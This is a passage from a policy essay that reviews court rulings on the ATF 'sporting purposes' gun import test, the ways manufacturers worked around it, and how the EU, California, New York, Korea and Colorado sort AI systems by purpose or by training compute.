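The Eleventh Circuit, in *Gun South, Inc. v. Brady* (1989), reversed that order by two votes to one. The statute doesn't mention suspending permits, but the majority held that an agency must have some power to correct its own mistakes, since otherwise companies could lawfully import large numbers of rifles that Congress meant to exclude. The majority also rejected the argument that the word "shall", which Congress had added in 1986, obliged ATF to let the rifles in, because ATF has to admit a gun only after deciding that it is a sporting gun.

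Gun South had also argued that the rifle hadn't changed since ATF approved it. The court answered that officials must give a gun's use as much weight as its structure. It read "generally recognized" as a "community standard", which can change over time even if the gun stays the same. A firm can therefore lose its approval because of what other people do with the product.

The evidence of changed use had little to do with sport, however. ATF's director cited police reports, several notorious murders, smuggling, and a 57 per cent rise in traces of assault-type rifles found at crime scenes. None of this shows whether anyone hunted with an AUG-SA. The court could accept the evidence because the case concerned only a ninety-day pause, for which ATF needed a reason to re-examine the rifles. ATF left crime out of its full review that July.

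The court also rejected the constitutional claims because the delay was short. It weighed a ninety-day delay, for a rifle that had made up 20 per cent of Gun South's imports in 1988, against the danger of letting in nearly three-quarters of a million rifles. It concluded that ATF did not have to hold a hearing before imposing the delay.

Judge Hoffman dissented, with regret. He reasoned that officials could resolve their doubts before approving a permit, because the statute lets them bring in a sample and test it. Once they had approved the permit, the word "shall" required them to allow the import. He added that a permit lasts only six months. One of Gun South's had expired in April and the other would expire in August, so a "temporary" suspension might have the same effect as a revocation. The majority had a good argument for letting ATF stop new orders, but a weaker one for making Gun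 South bear the cost of ATF's error, since the firm had asked first and received the wrong answer.

### Mitchell Arms: no compensation

The Eleventh Circuit told Gun South to take any claim for compensation to the Claims Court, which hears money claims against the federal government. Another importer, Mitchell Arms, brought such a claim there. It had contracted in 1986 to buy rifles from a Yugoslav state agency, and ATF revoked its import permits in November 1989. The company argued that the government had taken its property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires payment.

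The U.S. Claims Court dismissed the claim in *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1992) because the company had no property interest that the government could take. The Federal Circuit agreed in *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. U.S.* (1993), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1994. Mitchell did have a contract to buy the goods, but it could sell them in America only with the government's permission, which is not something a company can own.

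Judges have continued to cite the Federal Circuit's *Mitchell Arms* decision. After President Clinton embargoed Chinese arms in 1994 and ATF cancelled the permits for them, the Federal Circuit cited it in rejecting the importers' claims in *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States* (1996). Lawyers writing in Small Arms Review summarised the rule as meaning that an import authorisation can still be revoked after ATF grants it. Congress had already exempted Chinese shipments that were in port or on their way, so the importers got some of the protection that the court refused them. Judges cited *Mitchell Arms* again in 2023, in a case about fishing rights, and in 2024.

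### Springfield: the fullest reading of the statute

A court had its best opportunity to interpret the statute in a case about the SAR8 and SAR4800, the two Springfield rifles that lost their permits after the 1998 study. ATF wrote to Springfield before it acted. The company replied that ATF had approved the same rifles in 1989, but it sent no new information. ATF's director made the decision final in January 1999, and the appeals court in Washington upheld it in June 2002. FindLaw reproduces Judge Randolph's opinion in full.

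Springfield first argued from the word "or" in the statute, which covers guns that are particularly suitable for sport or readily adaptable to it. Even if its rifles were unsuitable with a large magazine, Springfield said, they were adaptable because they could take a small one. The court answered that "generally recognized" governs both halves of the phrase, so an importer must show that people generally recognise the gun as adaptable to sport, not just that somebody could adapt it. Springfield had offered the director no evidence of such recognition.

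The court also endorsed ATF's view, from its 1989 decision against Mitchell Arms, that the phrase refers to the gun as imported and not to changes an owner might make later. This is a strong argument against a firm that promises to convert a military rifle into a hunting rifle. It is weaker against Springfield, whose rifles needed no conversion because they could take either a five-round or a thirty-round magazine when they arrived.

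ATF therefore counted one ability and disregarded the other, though the rifles had both at the border. The court did not discuss this asymmetry directly. The best defence of it is that nearly every magazine-fed rifle can take a small magazine, so of the two abilities, only the ability to take a large military magazine distinguishes one rifle from another. Yet on this reading, "readily adaptable" adds very little to the test. It is hard to name a gun that people generally recognise as adaptable to sport but that would not also pass as suitable for it.

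On the magazine issue, the judges held only that ATF had fully explained why a rifle's ability to take large magazines now mattered, and that Springfield had produced nothing to contradict it. They did not hold that such a rifle can never be sporting. The company had said that some shooting sports require a large magazine, but it named no sport and supplied no proof. In court it relied on practical shooting, which it had not mentioned to ATF. The judges accepted that the meaning of "sporting purpose" may change over time, so a better-documented application might have raised a harder question.

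Springfield also complained that ATF's list of sports was too short. The court agreed with ATF that only traditional sports count, which excludes shooting at cans. Another appeals court had held that shooting at cans and bottles in a river qualified under the federal sentencing guidelines, which allow a shorter sentence for a felon who had a gun "solely for lawful sporting purposes". In a footnote, Judge Randolph distinguished that case partly because the guidelines lack the import statute's words "generally recognized".

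The opinion has two factual weaknesses. The court cited *Gilbert* when it wrote that police-style competition "has never been considered a sporting purpose", but *Gilbert* records that ATF did consider it one in 1982. The court also took ATF's rising trace counts to mean that criminal use of rifles with large magazines had increased, but a trace doesn't show which magazine a rifle had.

Finally, Springfield argued that ATF could not bar rifles it had approved for eight years. The court held that an agency may change its view if it gives a reasoned analysis showing that it has "deliberately changed, not casually ignored" its earlier policy. ATF's long published study easily met that standard. Springfield's case was also weakened because the record did not show why ATF had approved the rifles. The company could point to the permits but not to any finding, such as that the SAR8 was a good target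 rifle, that ATF would have had to rebut.

### After *Loper Bright*

For forty years, American courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still give weight to an agency's reasoning to the extent that it persuades them, an approach known as *Skidmore* after a 1944 case.

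*Gilbert* and *Gun South* are the most open to challenge of the four. Both courts wrote that they would follow ATF's reading unless there were "compelling indications" that it was wrong, and Judge Pittman applied that rule to the question of what counts as a sport. *Springfield* is less open to challenge because the judges said the choice between *Chevron* and *Skidmore* made no difference, since ATF's reasoning persuaded them and Springfield had no evidence. *Loper Bright* also left in place earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron*, so an importer can't reopen *Springfield* just because *Chevron* has been overruled.

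An importer could still sue in another part of the country, where *Springfield* is not binding, and present the evidence that Springfield lacked. It could also attack ATF's consistency, which is one of the things that makes an agency's reading persuasive. The court in *Springfield* believed ATF's interpretation had remained constant, but ATF's record on police-style competition is a counterexample.

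ATF's best answer would be that Congress gave it the decision. Under *Loper Bright*, courts must respect a statute that delegates a choice to an agency, and the 1968 Senate committee wanted the Treasury to have broad discretion. The 1968 text also required an importer to establish "to the satisfaction of the Secretary" that a gun was sporting, which is the sort of phrase that shows a delegation, but Congress deleted those words in 1986. In its May 2026 Federal Register notice, ATF claims only "some discretion" within the limits of the statute, and it rests its new rule for imported parts mainly on the "plain language".

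The new rule will have to meet the standard for reversals too. Everytown for Gun Safety (2026), a gun-control group, objected in August that ATF had "barely analyzed" or ignored the costs to public safety in several of its import and firearms proposals. The objection is that ATF gave too little explanation, and ATF won in 2002 because it had explained its decision. The Supreme Court has since raised the standard in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), which requires a more detailed explanation when a new policy upsets serious reliance on the old one. A firm in Springfield's position would have a better argument today, though it could still lose.

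### The Second Amendment argument

Gilbert argued in 1989 that the right to keep and bear arms includes a right to import them. The court rejected this in a few paragraphs, relying partly on a case which held that nobody has an absolute constitutional right to possess a gun. Gilbert's lawyer, Stephen Halbrook, is making a related argument today with much better precedents.

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to have a gun for self-defence. Under the current test, which the Court set in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), if the amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Smith, in *What Part of “In Common Use” Don’t You Understand?*, reads *Heller* as protecting any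 portable weapon in common use today.

Halbrook argues that the sporting-purposes test requires officials to ask about the wrong purpose, because a rifle that millions of people keep for self-defence fails if it isn't suited to hunting or target shooting. In an interview for Daily Caller News Foundation's *Is ATF's 'Sporting Purposes' Test A Dead Infringement Walking?* (2026), Halbrook described a lawsuit that could test this argument. A licensed importer would apply to bring in several specific rifles and attach documents showing that Americans commonly use them for lawful purposes. When ATF refused, the importer would sue together with people who wanted to buy the rifles.

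Even the law's history gives the argument some support. According to a footnote in *Gilbert*, the Senate committee did not want to interfere with imports of good-quality guns that people used for hunting, recreation "or for personal protection". But Congress left personal protection out of the statute.

Recent opinions about domestic bans help Halbrook more. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review Maryland's ban on AR-15 rifles in *Snope v. Brown*. Thomas dissented, arguing that AR-15s are plainly "Arms" and that Maryland would struggle to justify the ban. The conservative blog Legal Insurrection reported that in August 2026 a federal appeals court went further, voting ten to five to strike down New Jersey's bans on AR-15s and large-capacity magazines. The magazine ruling matters for imports because since 1998 ATF has excluded most modified rifles for their ability to take a large magazine.

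The main reply is that an import rule does not stop anyone from owning a gun. In 2025 the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held that a federal restriction on bringing home guns bought in another state was valid after *Bruen*. It treated the restriction as a commercial regulation, which is "presumptively lawful" unless it meaningfully constrains the right to keep and bear arms. By analogy, the import test constrains that right very little, because a buyer who cannot get a foreign rifle with a large magazine can usually buy an American one.

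Halbrook's side can answer that *Heller* did not allow Washington, D.C. to ban handguns just because residents could still own rifles. But Washington had banned a whole class of weapon, while the import test leaves the same class on sale from domestic factories. This distinction is persuasive for an ordinary semiautomatic rifle but would be weaker for a foreign design with no American equivalent. It would fail if a state or Congress applied "sporting purposes" to domestic sales.

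No importer appears to have filed Halbrook's suit in 2025 or 2026. Gun-rights groups have challenged other laws, as in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse), which contests the registration of silencers and short-barrelled rifles under the National Firearms Act. Importers also have a reason to wait, because ATF may soon approve applications that they would otherwise have to win in court. In April 2026 the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said that ATF was studying which rifles are generally recognised as sporting and that the study would continue for several months.

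The present government may not defend the test vigorously. The Justice Department (2026) sued California in the summer over a ban on common handguns. In October, it stopped broadly enforcing the registration rules that the silencer suit attacks, as Williams (2026) reported in *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles*. Some gun-rights advocates would still prefer a court ruling to leniency from the government. Bearing Arms' *No, Trump Should Not Declare Foreign Semi-Autos ‘Sporting’* (2025) argued that the banned rifles did suit match shooting, but that the Second Amendment is not about sport and the President should not rest the case on sport.

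### Discretion, approval and evidence

The first lesson of these cases for drafting a classification rule is that a vague purpose gives a lot of power to the officials who apply it. ATF accepted police-style competition in 1982 and rejected it in 1984, and it discounted large magazines in 1989 and made them decisive in 1998. It won in court each time an importer challenged the stricter position. Either political side can use this discretion. Giffords' *Issue new criteria to enforce the “sporting purposes” requirement* (2020) urged the next administration to tighten the test without new legislation, and Blanche's study may loosen it in the same way. After *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes independently, but this limits the agency's power only where the statute has a meaning for them to find, and Congress never defined "sporting". A law that sorted AI systems by an equally open phrase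 would give its regulator similar discretion.

Earlier approval gave firms almost no protection. Gun South had permits and two assurances, Mitchell Arms had a contract, and Springfield had eight years of lawful imports. All three lost, and Mitchell could not recover compensation. These outcomes follow largely from treating approval as a permission that officials can withdraw. A legislature that wants firms to rely on a classification therefore has to write the protection into the law, for example by fixing how long a decision lasts or by exempting goods already in transit.

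Congress removed the importer's burden of proof in 1986, but in practice importers still have to produce evidence. Gilbert lost partly because its videotape did not compare the USAS-12 with ordinary sporting shotguns, and Springfield lost partly because it had sent ATF no evidence about the sports it relied on. Once ATF has refused a permit, the importer must challenge the decision mostly with the documents it gave the agency beforehand. Halbrook's plan would therefore put the evidence into the application, and *Bruen* would then oblige the government to justify the rule. A legislature can settle the matter at the start by specifying whether a firm must prove that its product falls outside a regulated class or officials must prove that it falls inside.

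## How did manufacturers and importers get around the test?

Importers rarely beat ATF in court, but many could get around the test without winning there. They could redesign a gun until it passed, ship it in pieces, build it in the United States or sell it as a different kind of weapon. Each workaround relied on a particular feature of the rule. Congress and ATF tried to block several, with mixed results. Most of the workarounds were legal, and whether they also count as evasion depends on what the test is meant to keep out.

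### Taking features off rifles

Within a couple of years, foreign factories had removed all seven features on the 1989 checklist without changing the firing mechanism. Of the 59 redesigned models that ATF later identified, 39 descended from the AK-47, 8 from the FN FAL, 7 from the HK91 and HK93, 3 from the Uzi and 2 from the SIG SG550.

Importers brought in roughly 60,000 redesigned rifles a year, compared with about 100,000 of the original kind in the year before the 1989 suspension. Imports were unusually high that year, so the comparison may understate the trade's recovery.

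The figures for late 1997 are harder to interpret. Open permits and pending applications then covered about 1.6 million rifles, nearly four times the number that had arrived in the previous seven years. But almost all the applications had come in within five weeks, while senators were pressing for a suspension. Importers were probably trying to get permits before the rules changed, so the total reflects their expectations more than American demand for the rifles.

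Manufacturers could get around the checklist because it was public and complete, and because it listed parts they could leave off. It also limited ATF's discretion. The 1989 working group had intended a broad judgement, under which an official could have refused a rifle that still looked and worked like the military rifle it was based on. The 1998 magazine criterion was harder to design around because it covered a capability that many buyers wanted.

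### Adding features to handguns

Handgun makers had the opposite incentive, because ATF's points sheet, Form 4590, gives credit for features. A maker whose pistol scores too low can add some, such as the target grips in the earlier example.

Makers can get around the test because its points are interchangeable. A click-adjustable target sight earns ten points, the same as a firing-pin block, which helps to stop a dropped gun from going off, so a maker can choose whichever costs less. Congress would have welcomed some of the changes that earn points, such as added weight, which makes a pistol a little harder to hide. Buyers can undo others after the sale, for example by replacing target grips with smaller ones.

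The form's minimum dimensions limit this kind of redesign, because a handgun that falls short of them fails no matter how many points it earns. Import statistics don't identify which handguns makers refitted before import, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

### Importing the parts

Congress passed the 1968 law in response to a large import trade. *The Gun Control Act of 1968* (Vizzard, 1999), which draws on a 1975 study of the act by the law professor Franklin Zimring, describes large numbers of war-surplus weapons and inexpensive pistols and revolvers. Handgun imports passed a million in 1968 and fell by more than half the following year, once the test applied.

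Demand for cheap handguns did not fall when imports did. Röhm, a West German maker of inexpensive revolvers, supplied parts to its American subsidiary, RG Industries, which assembled them in Miami. The finished revolvers were never imported, so officials did not score them on Form 4590. In March 1981 John Hinckley shot President Reagan with one of these guns, a small .22 revolver of the kind that had worried Congress in 1968.

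Officials tested complete guns, so importers could avoid the test by bringing in the parts separately. Congress responded in 1986 by banning imports of frames, receivers and barrels. In 1990 it added section 922(r), which makes it illegal to assemble, from imported parts, a semiautomatic rifle or any shotgun "identical" to one that the test excludes. Section 922(r) doesn't cover handguns, which had started the parts trade, so the 1986 ban is still the main barrier for them.

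"Identical" is a hard word to enforce, because a rifle built from nineteen foreign parts and one American part might not be identical to the foreign original, even though it would shoot the same way. ATF settled the question in 1993 with a regulation that lists twenty kinds of part and allows an assembler to use no more than ten imported parts from the list in a rifle or shotgun that could not be imported whole.

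This limit is precise, and a company that keeps good records can follow it easily, but it measures where the parts came from. Two rifles can have the same features and rate of fire, yet one is legal and the other illegal because their makers bought triggers and stocks in different countries. The limit gives work to American parts makers but does little to change what the finished rifle can do. An officer also can't readily tell where a part came from by looking at the outside of the gun.

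The parts limit later helped importers get around the magazine criterion. Century Arms, an American company, imported Romanian AK-47-type rifles that passed at the border because they took only small magazines. It then reworked them in the United States to accept larger ones, fitted enough American parts to satisfy the limit, and sold them as the WASR-10. ATF's policy of judging a gun as it is at the border kept out military rifles that owners might convert for sport, but it also let in rifles that Century converted to a more military form after import.

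### Building the gun in the United States

A manufacturer can avoid the test completely by making the gun in America, because section 925(d)(3) applies only to imports. This gap exists partly because of who wanted import controls. Vizzard calls a 1958 bill by Senator John Kennedy of Massachusetts to limit imports of surplus military guns "clearly protectionist". Congress passed only a ban on reimporting military weapons that the United States had exported. American gun manufacturers and the National Rifle Association (NRA) also supported Senator Dodd's first gun bill, which restricted surplus imports. By 1968 the main stated reason for import controls was crime, but the rule still didn't cover guns made in America.

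Domestic companies quickly began making the kind of cheap handguns that the test kept out. In 1970 George Jennings founded Raven Arms near Los Angeles to make an inexpensive .25 pistol. It was less than five inches long, so a foreign copy would have failed the sheet's six-inch minimum. By the early 1990s Raven and a group of nearby companies, several of them run by Jennings's relatives and associates, made roughly a third of all handguns produced in the United States.

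Something similar happened with the Striker-12, the South African riot shotgun that ATF refused in 1984. An American company, SWD, sold a close copy called the Street Sweeper. In 1994 the Treasury restricted both guns and the USAS-12 under a different statute, the National Firearms Act of 1934. The Act imposes strict controls on "destructive devices", a category that includes guns with a bore wider than half an inch, but it exempts shotguns that the government finds are generally recognised as particularly suitable for sporting purposes. The Treasury decided that the three shotguns did not qualify for the exemption, so owners had to register them.

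The sporting-purposes idea applies to some American guns, but only those with bores wider than half an inch, and ordinary rifles fall well below that. American factories make AR-15s in large numbers. When the Supreme Court declined to review Maryland's rifle ban in 2025, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that Americans owned an estimated 20 to 30 million of them. At the 1990s rate, importers would have needed more than 300 years to bring in 20 million redesigned rifles.

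### Selling it as a different kind of gun

The National Firearms Act also covers rifles with barrels shorter than 16 inches. An owner had to register such a rifle and, until this year, pay a $200 tax to make or acquire one. Neither requirement applies to a pistol with the same barrel, because the law defines a rifle as a weapon designed, made and "intended to be fired from the shoulder". The distinction also matters to importers. Section 925(d)(3) excludes any weapon that the National Firearms Act covers, and ATF scores a pistol on Form 4590 but holds a semiautomatic rifle to the feature list.

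In November 2012 a licensed gun business sent ATF a stabilising brace, a device that attaches to the back of a heavy pistol, and described it as an aid for people with disabilities or limited strength. According to ATF's *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached “Stabilizing Braces”* (2026), the agency decided the brace did not turn a pistol into a rifle. Many other designs followed, and ATF classed some of the guns fitted with them as rifles. A brace can rest against the shooter's shoulder, so a braced pistol can do much of what a short-barrelled rifle does. NRA-ILA's *Updates to ATF Final Rule on Stabilizing Braces* (2023), from the NRA's lobbying arm, stresses that ATF had accepted since 2012 that braces served a legitimate function. By 2023 ATF estimated that Americans owned about three million braced guns.

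This workaround depended on a definition based on intended use. The maker said people would fire the gun with one hand, and ATF at first had little reason to disagree. When ATF tried to look past the maker's statement, it had trouble putting a method for doing so into writing.

The rule that ATF proposed in June 2021 relied on a worksheet for judging whether a braced pistol had features that made it easier to fire from the shoulder. More than 237,000 people and groups commented, and many called the worksheet confusing and too complex. The final rule, *Factoring Criteria for Firearms With Attached “Stabilizing Braces”* (2023), dropped it. Officials would instead ask whether the brace provided enough surface to fire from the shoulder, and then consider six other factors:

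- whether the gun's weight or length matched that of similar rifles;
- whether the distance from the trigger to the rear of the brace matched that of similar rifles;
- whether its sights worked only when a person fired from the shoulder;
- whether the gun needed the rear part in order to operate;
- how the manufacturer marketed it;
- how people in general were likely to use it.

The last two factors are evidence of objective intent, and the others are mostly features of the gun. Under the rule, ATF treated most braced pistols as short-barrelled rifles. Owners had until 31 May 2023 to register them without paying the tax. They could instead fit a longer barrel, permanently remove the brace, hand in the gun or destroy it.

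The rule barely took effect. A federal appeals court blocked it for one group of challengers eight days before the deadline, other courts soon protected more, and in November 2023 a Texas judge suspended it nationwide. Another Texas judge struck it down in June 2024, partly because it differed too much from the 2021 proposal. That August the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for seven Midwestern and Plains states, found that ATF had given no standard for how much surface area was too much, and had not explained how it would assess marketing or whose use of a gun would count as representative. The court did not object to weighing many factors, as long as the agency defined and explained them.

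A worksheet with exact criteria would have let manufacturers design braces that just passed, as Form 4590 does for pistols. The looser list that ATF adopted instead was harder to design around, but owners who measured their guns and read the published rule still could not be sure the guns were legal. Because a wrong guess could lead to criminal charges, the judges had good reason to insist on clearer criteria. The uncertainty is easier to accept at the border, where an importer who guesses wrong usually just loses a permit.

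In May 2026 ATF proposed to remove the rule from its regulations and return to judging each gun individually. The proposal was part of a package of 34 proposed and final rules that ATF announced in late April. On 16 November ATF's *Repeal*, a web page on the rules it is withdrawing, still listed the brace repeal as a proposal. Opponents who signed a comment that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in August counted the proposal among changes that threaten decades of progress on public safety.

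Striking down the rule left the statute's meaning unsettled. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that ATF had told a Texas court it could still apply the law to some braced pistols, because the earlier judgment concerned only the rule. Senator Cassidy's office (2026) published a letter in April in which senators accused the agency of continuing to enforce the rule's legal theory. ATF's notice states that it never investigated anyone solely for possessing a braced gun under the 2023 rule. Both accounts can be true, since the agency can drop its rule and still prosecute under the statute. This uncertainty may be worse for gun owners than a clear ban or clear permission.

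The brace has since lost much of its legal value for American owners. Congress cut the $200 tax to zero from January 2026, and in August a federal judge in Texas ruled that the registration requirements could not stand without the tax. Richer (2026) reported in *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* that the government did not appeal, and that the halt to enforcement it announced in October covers short-barrelled rifles. Foreign makers still have a reason to ship pistols, because the import statute excludes guns that meet the 1934 act's definition, and a decision not to enforce registration does not change that definition.

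Bump stocks, which let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, got around a different kind of definition, one based on mechanism. The 1934 act defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". ATF extended its regulations to cover bump stocks, but in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) the Supreme Court held that rifles fitted with them fall outside the definition, because the trigger resets between shots. ATF has since deleted the wording it added. A law based on rate of fire would probably have covered bump stocks, although it would have needed a way to measure how fast a person can shoot.

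### What happened to supply and crime

The test clearly changed which guns were imported. Its effect on the number of guns in the country is much less certain, because American factories could supply similar ones. Handgun imports fell after 1968 while domestic production of cheap pistols grew, though some of that growth would have happened anyway. The 1989 decision removed several features from imported rifles and probably reduced their number for a few years. The 1998 decision stopped a trade that was about to expand, but nobody knows how many of the rifles covered by import permits would have arrived, or how many buyers chose an AR-15 instead.

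The evidence on crime is even weaker. In 1997, when traces of the redesigned rifles were at their highest, these rifles made up about 0.5% of the guns that police asked ATF to trace. Even if the 1998 decision had removed every such rifle and no criminal had bought a substitute, the number of traced guns would hardly have changed. The decision could still have mattered if large magazines made shootings deadlier, but trace counts don't measure that.

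A better study would be hard to do. The import test applies to the whole country, so researchers have no comparable states without it. The test also changed at times when violent crime was changing for many other reasons, as in the long national decline that began in the early 1990s. It could have a small benefit that nobody can detect. The argument that the test reduces crime rests mostly on the reasonable assumption that some buyers won't find a substitute, or won't pay more for one.

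### Loophole or compliance?

The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, blamed ATF for the redesigned rifles. Its 1998 study, *Target America*, argued that the agency's gun-by-gun approach had served foreign manufacturers and importers better than the public. It proposed a comprehensive rule treating assault weapons as one class of firearm. The group also objected that ATF had conducted its review in private, while the NRA and some manufacturers organised many comments in favour of the rifles.

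Gun-rights advocates see the redesigns as ordinary compliance. They consider a bayonet mount or a separate pistol grip cosmetic, so in their view a manufacturer that removed such parts gave up nothing important and did exactly what ATF required. Orchid Advisors, a firm that helps gun businesses comply with the law, adds that makers "sporterized" military rifles to satisfy customers as well as the import rules. ATF approved the redesigned rifles for years, which supports the claim of compliance.

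The Violence Policy Center and gun-rights advocates both think that the seven features had little to do with how dangerous a rifle is. The Center concluded that ATF should have excluded the redesigned rifles too, while gun-rights advocates concluded that it should never have excluded the originals. Calling the features "cosmetic" doesn't settle which side is right, because if the features made no difference, the rifles of 1989 and 1997 were equally dangerous, and ATF could consistently have banned both or admitted both.

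On the narrower question of fault, the manufacturers have the better case for the years before 1998, because they complied with the list ATF had published. Calling that evasion assumes that the rule was meant to limit firepower, but ATF had decided in 1989 not to make magazine capacity decisive. ATF itself later changed its account of the test's purpose.

The Violence Policy Center was right that the checklist encouraged manufacturers to redesign their guns, but its remedy alone would not have been enough. ATF had already treated semiautomatic assault rifles as a single type in 1989. Any such class needs a boundary, and a manufacturer that knows the boundary can design a gun to fall just outside it. A rule of this kind works better when manufacturers can avoid it only by removing the dangerous ability itself. ATF moved in that direction with its magazine criterion in April 1998, a month after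 the study appeared.

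## How do AI laws sort systems today, and who argues for which method?

Congress wrote a purpose test for imported guns in 1968, and ATF added a capability criterion thirty years later. The European Union made a similar change to its AI Act in about three years. The European Commission's April 2021 draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose and had no rules for models that can do many different tasks. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were negotiating, and the Act they adopted in 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

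### The European Union's two tracks

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose falls in one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include employment, education, policing and border control. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose by what the provider has written about the system.

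Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a system with a listed high-risk purpose if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts job applications by date could qualify. One that builds a profile of each applicant could not, because the exemption never covers profiling. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its assessment. A national authority can later examine the system, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Gun importers are in a weaker position because ATF decides before the gun enters the country.

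The Act classifies general-purpose models by capability. Article 51 classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

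The 10^25 figure only creates a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it after considering factors such as test results, the type of data the model handles and how many businesses use it. A firm can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. This gives firms more room than handgun importers have under ATF's points sheet, where a gun that scores too low fails. The Commission can also change the figure without new legislation. It may need to, because the definition compares a model with the current leaders, and as they improve, more models will exceed 10^25 without having unusual abilities.

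One product can fall under both tracks. If the imaginary chatbot's model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the developer would owe the model duties whatever it called the chatbot, but would owe the high-risk duties only if it intended the chatbot for a listed use. Regulators also have to decide whether a problem lies in the model or in the app built on it. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may already have shaped the model. In a Chinese case about AlienChat, a chatbot app that produced obscene material, the court blamed the app's developers because the parts they had built around the model had led it to produce that material.

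Only the capability track is fully in operation. General-purpose model duties have applied since August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to begin that same month, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in July. The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. Apart from the list of banned practices, the Act's purpose rules have therefore not yet been tested in an enforcement case, and nobody knows how often authorities will overrule a provider.

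### California, New York, Korea and Colorado

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes computing that the developer later uses to modify the model, so a firm can't stay below the threshold by postponing part of the training. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people.

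California's threshold is conclusive, unlike the EU's, which only creates a presumption. A developer cannot exempt a model above California's threshold by arguing that it is harmless, and officials cannot add a dangerous model that falls below it. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend that legislators change the definition. This makes the rule easy to apply, but only the legislature can correct its errors.

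New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered smaller models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million, which would have made it harder to avoid the law through distillation. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's wording and gave oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

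Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has two triggers for extra duties, as the EU's law does. The first is "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Firms decide whether their own systems qualify, but they can ask the science minister to confirm the result, which lets them settle doubtful cases before facing an accusation. Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet conditions on how advanced they are and how widely their risks could spread.

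Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI in 2024 and repealed it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to automated technology that "is used to materially influence a consequential decision" in fields such as education and employment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law will start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the state's attorney general must adopt rules on the required disclosures by the same date.

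Colorado's law applies based on how a system is actually used, rather than on its declared purpose as in the EU. If an employer uses the writing-aid chatbot to rank applicants, Colorado's law can apply even though the developer never mentioned hiring. Colorado can judge a system by its later use because its law covers the business making the decision, whereas ATF has no control over what owners do with guns after import.

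| Law | Trigger | Who decides | How a firm can contest its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose in a listed area, or safety component of a regulated product | Provider, subject to correction by national authorities | Document that the system poses no significant risk, then challenge the authority's decision |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developer notifies, Commission can designate | Argue that the model is an exception, or ask for reassessment after six months |
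| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | No procedure, so a dispute would reach a court only if the state sued |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely the same as California's | Developer, under a new state office | No separate procedure for the model's status |
| Korea AI Basic Act, high-impact AI | Use in a listed field with serious effects on people | Firm | Ask the science minister to confirm the status |
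| Korea AI Basic Act, safety duties | At least 10^26 operations and further conditions | Firm, under criteria that the government sets | Dispute the count or the further conditions |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Actual use that materially influences a consequential decision | Business that develops or uses the system | Defend a case brought by the attorney general |

Elsewhere, officials mostly regulate uses, often because they are working with older laws. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier AI developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions targeted uses nearly four times as often as capabilities. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required model developers to evaluate their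 models.

### Federal practice in the United States

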